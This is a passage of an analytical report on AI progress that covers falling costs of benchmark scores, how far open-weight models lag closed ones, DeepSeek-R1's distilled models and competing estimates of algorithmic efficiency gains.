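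These rates are far higher than the 13-fold yearly average that Roodman and Emberson found, mostly because of the starting point. The high setting gained its last 12 points by running the same model 1,024 times on each puzzle. Measured from the low setting, the cost fell about 50-fold, or roughly 30-fold a year, while the score rose by 22 points. That is still faster than the average, but slower than the initial 75-fold yearly rate that Roodman and Bye report for scores that models have only just reached. A record that depends on running a model many times can become cheap very fast, because a slightly better model can reach the same score without the repetition.

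How long the record took to become cheap depends on what counts as cheap. GPT-5.2 Pro beat the record within a year, but at $12 per puzzle it still cost more than twice as much as a person. Fourteen months after the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less than a person, and another model may have done the same somewhat earlier.

Some of the fall in price may have little to do with general ability. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and the foundation had not yet tested a version without that training when it published the results. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, so later developers could also train on them, and they had 14 more months to tune their models to a famous benchmark. The foundation even has to send its unpublished puzzles through a company's servers whenever it tests a model there. The $0.52 is still a valid price for solving ARC-AGI-1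 puzzles, but these factors make it a less reliable guide to what other kinds of reasoning cost.

In March 2025 the foundation launched ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the format of ARC-AGI-1 but is harder for AI systems. It offers a partial check on whether progress on the first set carries over to new puzzles. Data Phoenix reported that the low setting of o3, which had scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, scored an estimated 4% on ARC-AGI-2. By the spring of 2026 the best models scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2 as well, so what they had learned was not confined to the first set.

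ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with interactive environments that an agent has to explore. The best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other companies' models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost per task against score, with lines connecting each model's results at different reasoning levels. According to the leaderboard, these lines typically flatten as a model gets more time to think.

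### How far open models are behind

One record on one benchmark is a narrow basis for judging how fast capabilities spread. The lag of open-weight models is a broader measure. It is the time from when a closed model first brings the absolute capability frontier to some level until an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run, reaches the same level.

Epoch AI measures this lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. It plotted the best model overall and the best open-weight model from January 2023 to October 2025, then measured how much later the open-weight line reached the same scores. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual cases varied far more. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the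 best closed model for some weeks in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the record by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the record-holding model was not significantly better. To test this, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's estimated index score to be higher than the record holder's, the lag is six months.

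Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows why the rule matters. Its index value was 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier. On the central estimates, Kimi had not caught up, but the roughly two-point gap is small compared with the uncertainty.

Epoch also measured the vertical distance, which averaged 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). This is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI reports that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take about seven months, which is much closer to the stricter lag of six months than to the headline figure of four. Four months is a reasonable estimate of how old a closed model must be before an open one is statistically hard to tell from it, but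 an open model will probably take longer to be as good.

Epoch AI gives two more reasons why the gap may be larger than it measured. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models.

### Cyber tasks and the cost of catching up

Open-weight models are not always cheap to run. The largest need several expensive chips, so the lag between open and closed models is not enough to work out how the cost-capability frontier moves. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured both the lag and the cost. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. It tests them on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software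 flaw, and on simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The simulated attacks showed a longer lag. One of them has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as a closed model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In 2025, it had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

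The later models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI found these costs per task at the developers' list prices:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 45 |

A user who could wait four or five months therefore got similar results on short tasks for between a fortieth and two fifths of the price. Because these two ratios are far apart and V4-Pro was the weaker of the two open models, the ratios look more like two points on a cost-capability frontier than a single rate of price decline.

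AISI treats the lag as time to prepare. Developers of closed models can monitor users and block attackers, but nobody can do this once people have downloaded a model's weights. Defenders with access to the best closed models have until an open model catches up to fix the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit. Cost also matters because it limits how many attackers can use the open model. In an October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the newer GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet distributed to build working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

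### Reaching a single gaming card

The lag measures cost more directly when the hardware budget is fixed. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a single NVIDIA RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card that then cost under $2,500, matched the best closed models 6 to 12 months after those models came out. On GPQA Diamond, for example, LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% in July 2025, one point less than OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier.

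The model needed is now much smaller, but Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use is probably longer. The estimate is also more than a year old and covers the cost of the card rather than the cost per task.

### Why a short lag can leave a large gap

If open models follow closed ones at a constant distance in time, they never catch up with the record. The distance in points depends on how fast the record rises:

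gap in points ≈ lag in years × rise of the record per year

With open models seven months behind and closed models gaining 14 points a year, the gap stays at about 8 points. At 6 points a year, the slower pace that Epoch AI gives for models without reasoning, the same lag would leave a gap of only 3.5 points. Faster progress by closed models can therefore widen the gap in points even if the lag stays at seven months.

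A single release can do the same. On the day Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro led it by 6 points on the index. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the lead grew to almost 8 points. Kimi's lag had grown by only three days, because it depends on when closed models passed Kimi's level, not on how much they have improved since.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found a similar pattern on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 had 51 points, a level that a closed model had first reached only 3.4 months earlier, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 60. On cyber tasks, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation likewise judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model at its release and still well below the strongest closed American models, as CAISI reported. Its finding and AISI's lag of 4 to 7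 months are compatible.

Measured lags also cover only the levels that open models have reached, so a closed model that jumps far ahead does not affect the average until an open model catches up. For this reason, AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that it saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In October, Epoch AI put the lag on its own cyber index at 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The two organisations use different tests, so Epoch AI's higher figure alone does not show that the lag has grown.

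### Lags on a benchmark near its ceiling

A saturated benchmark hides most of the gap and can hide much of the lag. The scores that Epoch AI collected for its study of gaming cards include o1, EXAONE 4.0 and xAI's Grok 4, which held the highest scores of the models listed when EXAONE came out:

| Measure | o1 (December 2024) | EXAONE 4.0 (July 2025) | Grok 4 (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 84 | 82 | 87 |
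| GPQA Diamond | 75 | 74 | 87 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 52 | 51 | 68 |

EXAONE is slightly behind o1 in every row. It trails Grok 4 by 17 points on the index and 13 on GPQA Diamond, but by only 5 on MMLU-Pro, where there was little room left to improve. Someone who looked only at MMLU-Pro would conclude that a gaming card could run a model nearly as good as the best in the world.

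The estimated lag becomes unreliable because old and new models have such similar scores. On MMLU-Pro, the seven months of progress between o1 and Grok 4 added 3 points, so an error of 2 points shifts the estimate by almost five months. On GPQA Diamond, where those months added 12 points, the same error shifts it by about five weeks. If an analyst also treats an open model as caught up whenever its score is not statistically significantly different from the closed model's, such errors mostly shorten the estimated lag. In the extreme case, all good models score close to the maximum, and an open model appears level with the newest closed one even if it is far behind on harder tasks.

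Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within two points of the maximum on ARC-AGI-1, so an open model that scored 97% would seem to have caught up with the whole field.

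## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models and later cheap reasoners

A small model can get close to the record score by learning from a model that is already near it. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, along with six much smaller models trained on samples from R1's development. People who could not run R1 themselves could now run a model that scored well in mathematics and science, but none of the small models matched R1 in a single attempt.

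### How DeepSeek trained the students

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The team started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text, and fine-tuned it by continuing its training on a few thousand selected examples of readable reasoning. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and logic problems whose answers a program can check.

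The team used the resulting intermediate model as the teacher, generating several solutions to each of a large set of problems and keeping only those that were correct, readable and in a single language. This produced about 600,000 reasoning samples. Another 200,000 samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came largely from the process DeepSeek had used for V3, its earlier model without reasoning.

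DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on these 800,000 samples, then applied another round of reinforcement learning to produce R1. It also fine-tuned six existing open models on the same samples, in two or three passes through the data. Four were Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two were Llama models from Meta, with 8 and 70 billion. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the six models. Guo and colleagues expected that it would have improved them substantially, so their scores don't show the limit of what models of their size could do.

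The fine-tuning took little compute. The samples averaged about 5,400 tokens and totaled 4.3 billion. At six operations per parameter per token, two or three passes with the 32-billion-parameter student take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. V3-Base uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a thousand times as much. Counting the teacher's compute as part of the student's affects estimates of effective compute and how laws with compute thresholds apply.

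The samples were also cheap to create, at $10,000 by Guo and colleagues' estimate (5,000 GPU hours at a rental price of $2 an hour). All the training that turned V3-Base into R1, including an experimental forerunner called R1-Zero, cost $294,000 at the same price. Neither figure includes the training of V3-Base.

### Close to the teacher in mathematics, less so in science

DeepSeek tested the distilled models on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2024, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high school students. It averaged the scores over 64 attempts at each question. The table adds R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, and GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering. DeepSeek lists o1-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model at the time, alongside the distilled models on R1's model card.

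| Model | Parameters (billions) | Used per token (billions) | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | not public | not public | 79.2 | 75.7 |
| R1 | 671 | 37 | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | not public | not public | 63.6 | 60.0 |
| Llama student | 70 | 70 | 70.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen student | 32 | 32 | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 | 14 | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Llama student | 8 | 8 | 50.4 | 49.0 |
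| Qwen student | 7 | 7 | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 1.5 | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | not public | not public | 9.3 | 49.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student beat o1-mini on both tests but had a lower rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site (1,691 against 1,820).

The distilled models kept more of R1's ability in mathematics than in science. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 91% of R1's score on AIME, but on GPQA Diamond, where guessing earns 25%, it kept 80% of R1's lead over guessing. The difference is larger for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, but on GPQA it beat guessing by only 9 points, compared with 25 for GPT-4o. A likely reason is that GPQA requires many facts as well as a method for working through a problem, and such a small model has little room to store facts.

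Results from R1's development help separate the effect of the training samples from that of the base model. V3-Base scored 78.1% on AIME and 71.2% on GPQA after training on the 800,000 samples but before its last round of reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter student, trained on the same samples, scored 5.5 and 9.1 points lower, probably mostly because its base model was smaller. The base model also matters at similar sizes. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, built on a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, beat the slightly larger Llama student by 5 points on AIME and tied with it on GPQA.

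### Which students are actually cheaper to run

A much smaller model is not always much cheaper to run. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model uses all of its parameters, so it does nearly as much arithmetic per token as R1. But it has 21 times fewer parameters to store, so it needs less memory and can run on far more modest hardware.

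If all the models write answers of similar length, the 70-billion-parameter Llama student does almost twice as much arithmetic as R1 and scores lower on both tests, so R1 is the better choice when only arithmetic matters. The 14-billion-parameter student does less than half as much arithmetic as R1 and scores 10 points lower on AIME and 12 lower on GPQA. If memory matters most, the Llama student is a reasonable choice for GPQA, where it had the best score of the six students, but not for AIME, where the 32-billion-parameter student did better.

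A user can also raise a small model's score by running it repeatedly. With 64 attempts per problem and a majority vote on the answer, the 7-billion-parameter student's AIME score rises from 55.5% to 83.3%, above R1's score for a single attempt. But 64 attempts with 7 billion parameters take about 12 times as much arithmetic as one attempt by R1, again assuming answers of equal length. Voting also raises R1's score, to 86.7%.

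### Distillation against reinforcement learning

Guo and colleagues also tested whether a small model could reach the same scores without a teacher. They applied reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps. Each step used 512 attempts at problems, so the model made over five million attempts. The distilled model started from the same base and learned from 800,000 finished samples.

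| Training of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher on all four benchmarks, by 26 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. It led by less than 3 points on MATH-500, an easier mathematics benchmark on which both models scored above 90%.

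Still smaller models did even worse with reinforcement learning alone. Early in the project, the team tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The method worked to some extent on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had built for mathematics. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5%, though it had a newer base.

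One explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reward correct solutions that the model already finds sometimes. A weak model rarely finds any for hard problems, but a teacher can show it complete solutions. The experiment used only one reinforcement learning recipe, so a better one might narrow the gap. The experiment also didn't test how to make a better teacher.

Guo and colleagues call distillation economical and effective, but write that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Both need more compute than distillation, and a developer who only distils depends on someone else to pay for them.

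### The students against the records of 2026

The records have moved a long way since then. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B*, a page of results for the 32-billion-parameter student, lists its scores with those of other models of its time and the best score on record, as of May 2026:

| Benchmark | Distilled 32B (%) | o1 (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | Best score by May 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
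| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 56 | 73 | 8 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 64 | 77 | 55 | 96 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 46 | 76 | 59 | 82 |
| BALROG (games) | 20 | not listed | 33 | 68 |

The student is now 44 points behind the record in mathematics and 32 behind in science. On GPQA Diamond, its score and its gap with o1 are about the same as in DeepSeek's own tests. In mathematics, it was less than 7 points behind o1 on AIME 2024 but is 17 behind on the mock exams. This is weak evidence because the two sets contain different problems, but it suggests that the AIME 2024 result somewhat overstated the student's mathematical ability.

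The last two rows show how narrow the student's skills were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024 that does not use long reasoning, was far behind the student in mathematics but clearly ahead of it on LiveBench and in games. DeepSeek's samples were mostly mathematics and code, and the student improved in those subjects.

Long agentic tasks were largely missing from the training. Nearly all the samples were single exchanges, R1 could not use tools such as search engines, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. R1 solved 49% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and DeepSeek did not report scores for the distilled models. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports that the best independently measured score in July 2026 was 97%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

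The records Kaliaperumal collected were lower on harder agentic benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, with 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, with 53%. A developer copying such abilities by DeepSeek's method would need a teacher model that already has them and training samples that record whole sequences of actions.

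Newer distilled models are harder to assess because developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation. This made it hard for Ho and colleagues to exclude distilled models from their estimate. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 is the same size as DeepSeek's student, but readers can't tell from its scores how LG achieved them. A developer may not even know how much its model has learned from other models. Guo and colleagues report that some of the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models without anyone intending it.

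### GPT-5.6 Luna against GPT-5.5

Cheap models from large companies also show how far low-cost reasoning has come. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in three versions, with Luna as the cheapest and Sol as the most capable. OpenAI has not published how it trained Luna, so Luna may or may not be distilled.

At launch, Luna cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model from eleven weeks earlier, cost $5 and $30. Kaliaperumal compared them on the 23 benchmarks for which OpenAI had published both scores. Luna scored higher on 9 and lower on 14.

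Kaliaperumal stresses that Luna's wins were mostly on agentic and professional work, where it was ahead on 7 of 10 benchmarks. Luna therefore won only 2 of the other 13. The grouping is Kaliaperumal's own, however, and one of the seven wins was on GraphWalks, which tests reasoning over long inputs rather than professional work. Luna's losses included GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The largest gap Kaliaperumal reports was on a test of recalling details from long texts, where Luna scored 41% and GPT-5.5 scored 82%.

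An independent test supports the claim about software. Using results from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, Kaliaperumal calculated a SWE-bench Verified score of 92.9% for Luna and 82.6% for GPT-5.5. Luna was 4 points below the record, but scores on the benchmark were close to the maximum. Kaliaperumal also cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that software maintainers would reject a growing share of the solutions that pass SWE-bench.

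Luna dominates GPT-5.5 for a buyer who only needs software fixes, as long as it uses no more than five times as many tokens per task. For a buyer who needs all 23 abilities, neither model dominates the other. The claim that last quarter's best model now costs a fifth as much is therefore accurate for some tasks and wrong for others, such as finding a detail in a long contract. OpenAI later cut Luna's price by 80%. If that cut applied to both input and output tokens, Luna's price per token fell to a twenty-fifth of GPT-5.5's launch price.

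Kaliaperumal compared costs per task within the GPT-5.6 family, using data from Artificial Analysis for 15 combinations of model and reasoning effort. At maximum effort, moving from Luna, the cheapest version, to Terra, the middle one, added about 4 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and multiplied the cost by 2.6. Moving on to Sol, the best version, added about 4 more points and multiplied the cost by another 1.9, so Sol cost about five times as much as Luna for roughly 8 more points. Every Terra setting was dominated by some setting of Luna or Sol, so at those prices a buyer looking only at this index and the cost per task had no reason to choose Terra.

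### A tenth of the training compute and a higher bill

A model can also take much less compute to train than an older one and still cost more to use. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The older model uses all 72 billion of its parameters for each token, while the newer one uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion (the "A3B" in its name). Training the newer model took roughly 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a tenth of what the older model took.

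With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-30B-A3B scores higher than the fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-72B. It also costs more per task, because providers charge a similar price per token for both models and the newer one writes many more tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B dominates the older model on a plot of score against training compute, but neither dominates on a plot of score against cost per task.

The two base models have similar scores before fine-tuning, so the newer model leads only after later training and with long reasoning. Its cheaper training saves money for a developer who answers few questions, but with millions of users the extra tokens may cost more than the training saved.

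The similar price per token is surprising because the newer model does about 24 times less arithmetic per token, judging by active parameters. Memory and other costs do not shrink in the same proportion, and providers may also have taken a larger margin. The price of an open model can therefore be a poor guide to the computing it needs.

Distillation from a reasoning model can lead to the same trade-off, because the students learn from long answers. The mathematics samples that DeepSeek used averaged 6,100 tokens. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,800 reasoning tokens per problem and solved 62% of them, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 25%. A student that wrote as much as R1, at a twelfth of GPT-4o's price per token, would cost about as much per problem as GPT-4o. Developers can also use distillation to train a model to reach the same answers with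 less reasoning.

### Does distillation explain the fall in inference costs?

After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the cost of inference for a given score falls about threefold a year. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, proposes that distillation is the main reason. As the best models improve, developers can use them to train better small models, which then reach scores that used to require a large model.

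A commenter objected that distillation should produce only a one-time gain. When developers first adopt it, small models suddenly improve relative to large ones. After that, the small and large versions of each new generation should improve at the same pace unless the distillation method gets better.

Byrnes replied with an example. Suppose Alice distils an older version of Claude Opus into a model with 100 billion parameters. Bob distils a newer, better version and needs only 40 billion parameters to reach the same benchmark scores. Bob's model is 2.5 times smaller, although he used the same method. The commenter was right that the gap between teacher and student can stay constant, but these estimates measure inference costs at a fixed score, and the model size needed to reach it keeps falling as long as the teachers improve. The commenter largely accepted this.

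In DeepSeek's experiments, the 14-billion-parameter student beat the 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on all four benchmarks used in that comparison. On AIME alone, even the 7-billion-parameter student beat it. Distillation here reduced the size needed for a given score by a factor of at least 2.3. On AIME the factor was at least 4.6, although the 7-billion-parameter student had the advantage of a base model specialised in mathematics. A threefold fall in cost is in the same range.

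This supports Byrnes's mechanism but cannot show that it repeats every year. DeepSeek compared a model that had a teacher with one that had none, so it measured only the single gain the commenter described. To test the rest of the argument, someone would have to distil several generations of teachers into the same base model and measure how quickly the size needed for a fixed score falls.

There are other possible causes. Mixture-of-experts designs reduce the arithmetic per token whether or not the model learned from a teacher, as the two Qwen models show. Providers have also found ways to run the same model more efficiently, for example by storing its parameters in fewer bits. Byrnes accepts that such improvements matter but argues that they have a ceiling, since a parameter cannot take up less than one bit. That is a good reason to doubt that they can continue for decades, but they could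 still have been a major cause over the 19 months that Gundlach and colleagues studied. Their threefold estimate combines all these causes.

Even if distillation explained the entire threefold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to algorithms, it would not explain the whole fall in prices. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add up, that gain is 70% of the yearly price decline among undominated models on GPQA Diamond and just under half on the mathematics benchmark. If the corrections for competition and hardware are right, these percentages are upper limits on distillation's contribution.

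Byrnes says he wrote the essay quickly, and he has no experience training language models. Distillation plausibly caused much of the threefold gain, but nobody has yet measured its share.

### Following the record or helping to raise it

If Byrnes is right, falling costs depend on improvements in the best score. Once developers have distilled the best available model into a small one as well as they can, further gains have to come from elsewhere. If the best score then stopped rising for a long time, prices would fall more slowly too, though perhaps only after developers had caught up with existing models. DeepSeek's release fits the view that distilled models lag behind the best score. None of its six distilled models matched R1 in a single attempt, and R1 only tied with o1 in mathematics and scored below it in science.

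Cheap samples and small experiments can help developers build the next record holder. DeepSeek used its $10,000 worth of samples to train the large V3-Base as well as small models. The intermediate model that generated the reasoning samples scored 74.0% on AIME 2024, and V3-Base reached 78.1% after training on the filtered samples, so a large model can outperform its teacher if developers remove the teacher's mistakes. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, though, so the gain is little more than one problem. DeepSeek also tested its reinforcement learning on a model with 30 billion parameters, and the good results gave the team the confidence to scale up to the full-sized model. But small experiments can mislead. If DeepSeek had relied on its early trials on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, it might have concluded that the method behind R1 did not work.

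## Training compute for a fixed score: estimates from 3 to 60 times less each year

Matching an existing score usually takes less training compute than reaching it first did. Researchers' central estimates of this catch-up progress range from 3-fold to about 60-fold a year. If a score takes 10^25 FLOP today, in two years it would take 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP at the low rate and 2.8 × 10^21 at the high rate. TheSecond figure is little more than DeepSeek used to fine-tune its 32-billion-parameter student model. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted as training and which models they compared.

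### Threefold a year for predicting text

The low figure is also the oldest. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied 231 models from the years 2012 to 2023. They looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and scored each model on how well it predicted Wikipedia articles and an older collection of text called the Penn Treebank. They started from a known scaling law, in which a model's prediction error, or loss, depends on its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

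loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The team represented progress by multiplying N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the release date, so that a parameter or a token counts for more in a newer model. In the best-fitting version, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers worked, gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. In a review of the field, Epoch AI reports a later recalculation on updated data that widened the range to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

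The equation treats all developers as equally good at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can distort the result. For training data, the estimated rate of progress is the yearly fall in log loss divided by β, the return to more data. If developers with poor methods compensate by using more data, large datasets seem to help less than they do, so the regression underestimates β and overstates progress. If the developers with the best methods also have the most data, the regression understates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

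Experiments that hold the methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 regression gives about 0.04, so the regression could overstate progress by a factor of nine. Dividing the growth rate behind a threefold yearly gain by nine leaves a gain of 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 paper, concedes in the Epoch AI review that the argument is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

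### A line for each score level

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, used a simpler method on newer models. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes at least some of the gains from training after pre-training. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks.

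For every fifth point on the index, Scher found the first model in the data to reach that score, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. For each score, he fitted a line to the logarithm of these models' training compute against their release dates. The line's slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score.

| Index score | Models on the line | Dates of first and last model | Yearly fall (factor) | Scher's weight |
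|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023, August 2025 | 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023, April 2024 | 70 | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023, July 2025 | 11 | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023, July 2025 | 9 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024, July 2025 | 210 | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024, September 2025 | 17 | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | January 2025, September 2025 | 26 | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | January 2025, September 2025 | 16 | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | February 2025, September 2025 | 30,000 | 8 |
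| 50 | 2 | August 2025, September 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | August 2025, September 2025 | 11 | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | August 2025, September 2025 | 6 | 0 |

The median of the twelve slopes is a 16-fold reduction a year. Scher also took a weighted average of the slopes on a logarithmic scale, choosing the weights by judgement, and got 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

The higher figure owes a lot to the line at 45 points. That line has 12% of the weight but supplies 30% of the weighted sum. Without it the average drops to 25-fold, and without the line at 25 points as well it drops to 17-fold, almost the same as the median. The median is therefore the better summary of this table. Scher's own expectation for the following year, which also takes other studies into account, was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. (The two Qwen models compared earlier fit the 60-fold trend, but a single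 pair says little about the average.)

The line at 45 points is so steep partly because it begins with xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute to train. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute by Epoch's estimate. Training did not become ten times more efficient in that week. OpenAI's o1 had probably reached the level before either model, but Scher left it out for lack of a good compute estimate.

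A commenter on the post argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B drove the whole result, since both developers had made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim but still thought the method unreliable, because choices that should hardly matter change the results so much. For example, when Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, one line implied a fall by a factor of 2.65 × 10^16 a year. Scher replied that he didn't trust the exact figures either, but that even the low ones were mostly above the 3-fold he had believed before.

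The commenter also suggested separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama and with the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Separate rates would be more useful than an average, but the developers of those closed models do not publish their training compute.

Errors in the compute estimates can also bias the rate upwards. If Epoch's estimate for a model is too low, the model looks unusually efficient and ends up on the line. A model with too high an estimate drops off the line, unless it was the first to reach its level. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of 200-fold a year because of a few such errors, which he then corrected.

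### One dataset, many rates

Estimates based on a fixed score depend on which score is chosen. In Epoch AI's example from image recognition, early methods can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so the saving looks small. They might not reach a hard target with any realistic amount of compute, so nearly all the progress then seems to come from better methods. A statistical model that covers all scores at once avoids this choice, but as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out, it needs a lot of data and assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to hold exactly.

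Ho and colleagues took this second route in their Rosetta Stone paper, published the same month as Scher's post. In their equation, capability equals k times the natural logarithm of training compute, plus b, which represents the quality of methods and data. They estimated k from 12 models, four in each of three Llama families, and got an average of 0.168. They could then calculate b for every other model whose training compute was known. Among models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

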